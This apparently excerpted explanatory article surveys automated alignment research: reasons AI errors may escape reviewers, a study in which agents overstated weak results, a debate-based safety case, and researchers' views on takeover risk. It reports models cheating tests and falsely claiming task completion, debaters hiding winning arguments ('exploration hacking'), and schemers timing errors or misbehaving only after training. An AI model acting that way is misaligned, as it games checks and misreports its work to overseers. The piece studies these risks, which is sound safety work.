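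Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch:

- **Training on approval.** If developers train an AI on what reviewers accept, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI might store a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which tells the model being tested what is going on. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
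- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same training and may share the same blind spots.
- **Volume.** AI can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and hidden connections between papers are harder to spot in a large collection.
- **Arguments that nobody can follow.** A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts that people don't have.

Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. People can easily catch many of these errors, so the figures aren't evidence that reviewers will miss misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often reviewers would miss it.

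One way to prepare an agent for this kind of work is to train it on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design better tests. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent learns to predict something else, and nobody can check how well it does on the harder task.

The other way is scalable oversight. Breaking up a safety assessment leaves questions such as "How much does this experiment on a small model reveal about the next agent?", which experts may answer differently. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method recombines them satisfactorily.

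They suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check closely. Researchers would score these studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the conclusions of the full body of research. They also suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would measure how often reviewers miss errors, which the argument leaves open.

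### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and more for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

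The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ruled out their own hypotheses using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures occurred.

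The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. In this case, AI could recognise poor research more easily than it could produce good research, which is encouraging for using AI assistants as checkers.

However, the test was easy for the reviewers because they had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers. Nobody will have that advantage when an AI answers an alignment question that no person has answered. The papers were also plainly poor, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers would have caught a subtle error in a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers, who knew an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach.

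Exaggerations are easier to catch when a reader can compare them with a measurement. If an AI invents a training method and its write-up overstates the gain, a reader can check the claim against the measured result, but the reader has no such result to check when a write-up overstates how much an experiment reveals about future AI.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for an AI that is trained by debate and then does research inside an AI company. They restricted the AI to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expected people's judgement to be less biased.

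The company would use two copies of the AI. One is a planning oracle that discusses research ideas with staff and can't run code. The other is an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff give the agent a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and staff reset the data centre. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the company keeps training the AI on the results. Staff use a paper only if it passes several further debates.

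The argument depends on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play close to their best strategies | A proof that such debaters can exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the AI hasn't avoided some winning strategies on purpose |
| Debaters that play this well give wrong answers no more than a small share of the time | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Evidence that small errors won't change the conclusions, and that people have no serious shared biases |
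| The error rate stays that low when the company uses the AI | Continued training on new answers and actions | A substitute for this training when one error could be disastrous |
| That many errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how the AI could do harm and how many bad actions this would take | Assurance that separate runs can't work together, and that subtly misleading papers can't do lasting damage |

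The researchers call the gap in the first claim "exploration hacking". A debater might withhold a winning objection to keep people from learning of it. If it never raises the objection in training, the developers never reward it for doing so, and it keeps withholding it. One possible test is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back good arguments. The researchers had several ideas like this but no reliable method.

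The second claim compares debate with a process too long to run, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The hope is that debate gives the same answers as this process, and that they are mostly true. But experts can't set out everything they know as a chain of steps. Judges can also accept a false argument that uses a word in different senses in different branches, because each judge sees only one branch.

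The fourth claim depends on counting errors. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and it would need 30 bad actions in one run to sabotage a paper without anyone noticing (these numbers are invented). That is an average of ten bad actions per run. If they occur at random, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But the researchers treat the remaining errors as if a highly competent schemer had chosen them. Such an agent could make no errors in two runs and 30 in the third, with the same average. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run as well as a low average.

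For a decision like approving the flood-wall plan, one error may be enough to cause a disaster. In that case, the fourth claim fails. The third fails too, because retraining the AI after the flood doesn't help the town, and an AI that behaved well only during training could wait to misbehave until the decision that matters. The researchers suggest generating many candidate actions and debating them before the AI carries any of them out, but they don't expect this to solve the whole problem. They judge that the argument as a whole "isn't that strong with current techniques".

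The sketch could still indirectly help with high-stakes decisions. If an early AI can do alignment research under these restrictions, no single paper has to be perfect, and the research might lead to better ways of checking more capable systems. At some point, though, people would have to decide whether the accumulated research is good enough to rely on.

### What Irving, Yudkowsky and Christiano expected in 2026

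Irving, who helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, left government to co-found Resolution, an alignment research non-profit that launched as Sequent. In a post, Irving announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Resolution aims to give people better reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, and it plans to use AI heavily to find those reasons.

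Irving wants more than experiments on current models mainly because they only provide evidence about AI at or below human level. He told 80,000 Hours about a DeepMind model from around 2022 that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without making racist statements. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects a much larger change when AI passes human ability. He said more capable models probably carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably, but developers rely on this too much. He recalled disagreeing with Dario Amodei about this in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up.

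Resolution proposes combining experiments with theory. Researchers can write a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent debater and try to prove whether a form of oversight works on it. They can also study whether ordinary training would find the honest strategies that debate relies on. People can use both theory and experiments to filter out AI-written research that only looks like progress. Resolution doesn't treat even a formal proof as enough, because the mathematical models will be much simpler than real AI. It is not confident that automated research will succeed in time, and it wants to stay independent of AI companies partly so that it can speak out if it finds only obstacles.

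Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He and Irving debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. Besides his doubts about inspecting an AI's output, Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that people must succeed the first time, because failure would kill them. If he is right, research that passes every available check could still fail on that first attempt. Resolution argues that AI as capable as people must, by definition, be able to do alignment research, though it may become misaligned before it has done enough.

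In November 2026, Christiano was less hopeful than his earlier replies to Yudkowsky might suggest. According to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Better ways of grading AI's work, and fixes for the tricks models use to earn reward without doing the task, should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

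He thought this period could be very close. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer to 10% than 1%. He doubted that companies assessed risk well enough to notice when things began to go wrong. If they then tried to delay, someone might steal the AI or the methods for building it. He therefore wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods had caught up, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

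Even if each approach is more likely to fail than to work, at least one may still be likely to work. To use invented figures, if three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and their chances were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But approaches that rely on the same people's judgement could fail together. And if only one worked, people would have to recognise which one before they trusted a superintelligence to it, perhaps with only months to check AI-written research.
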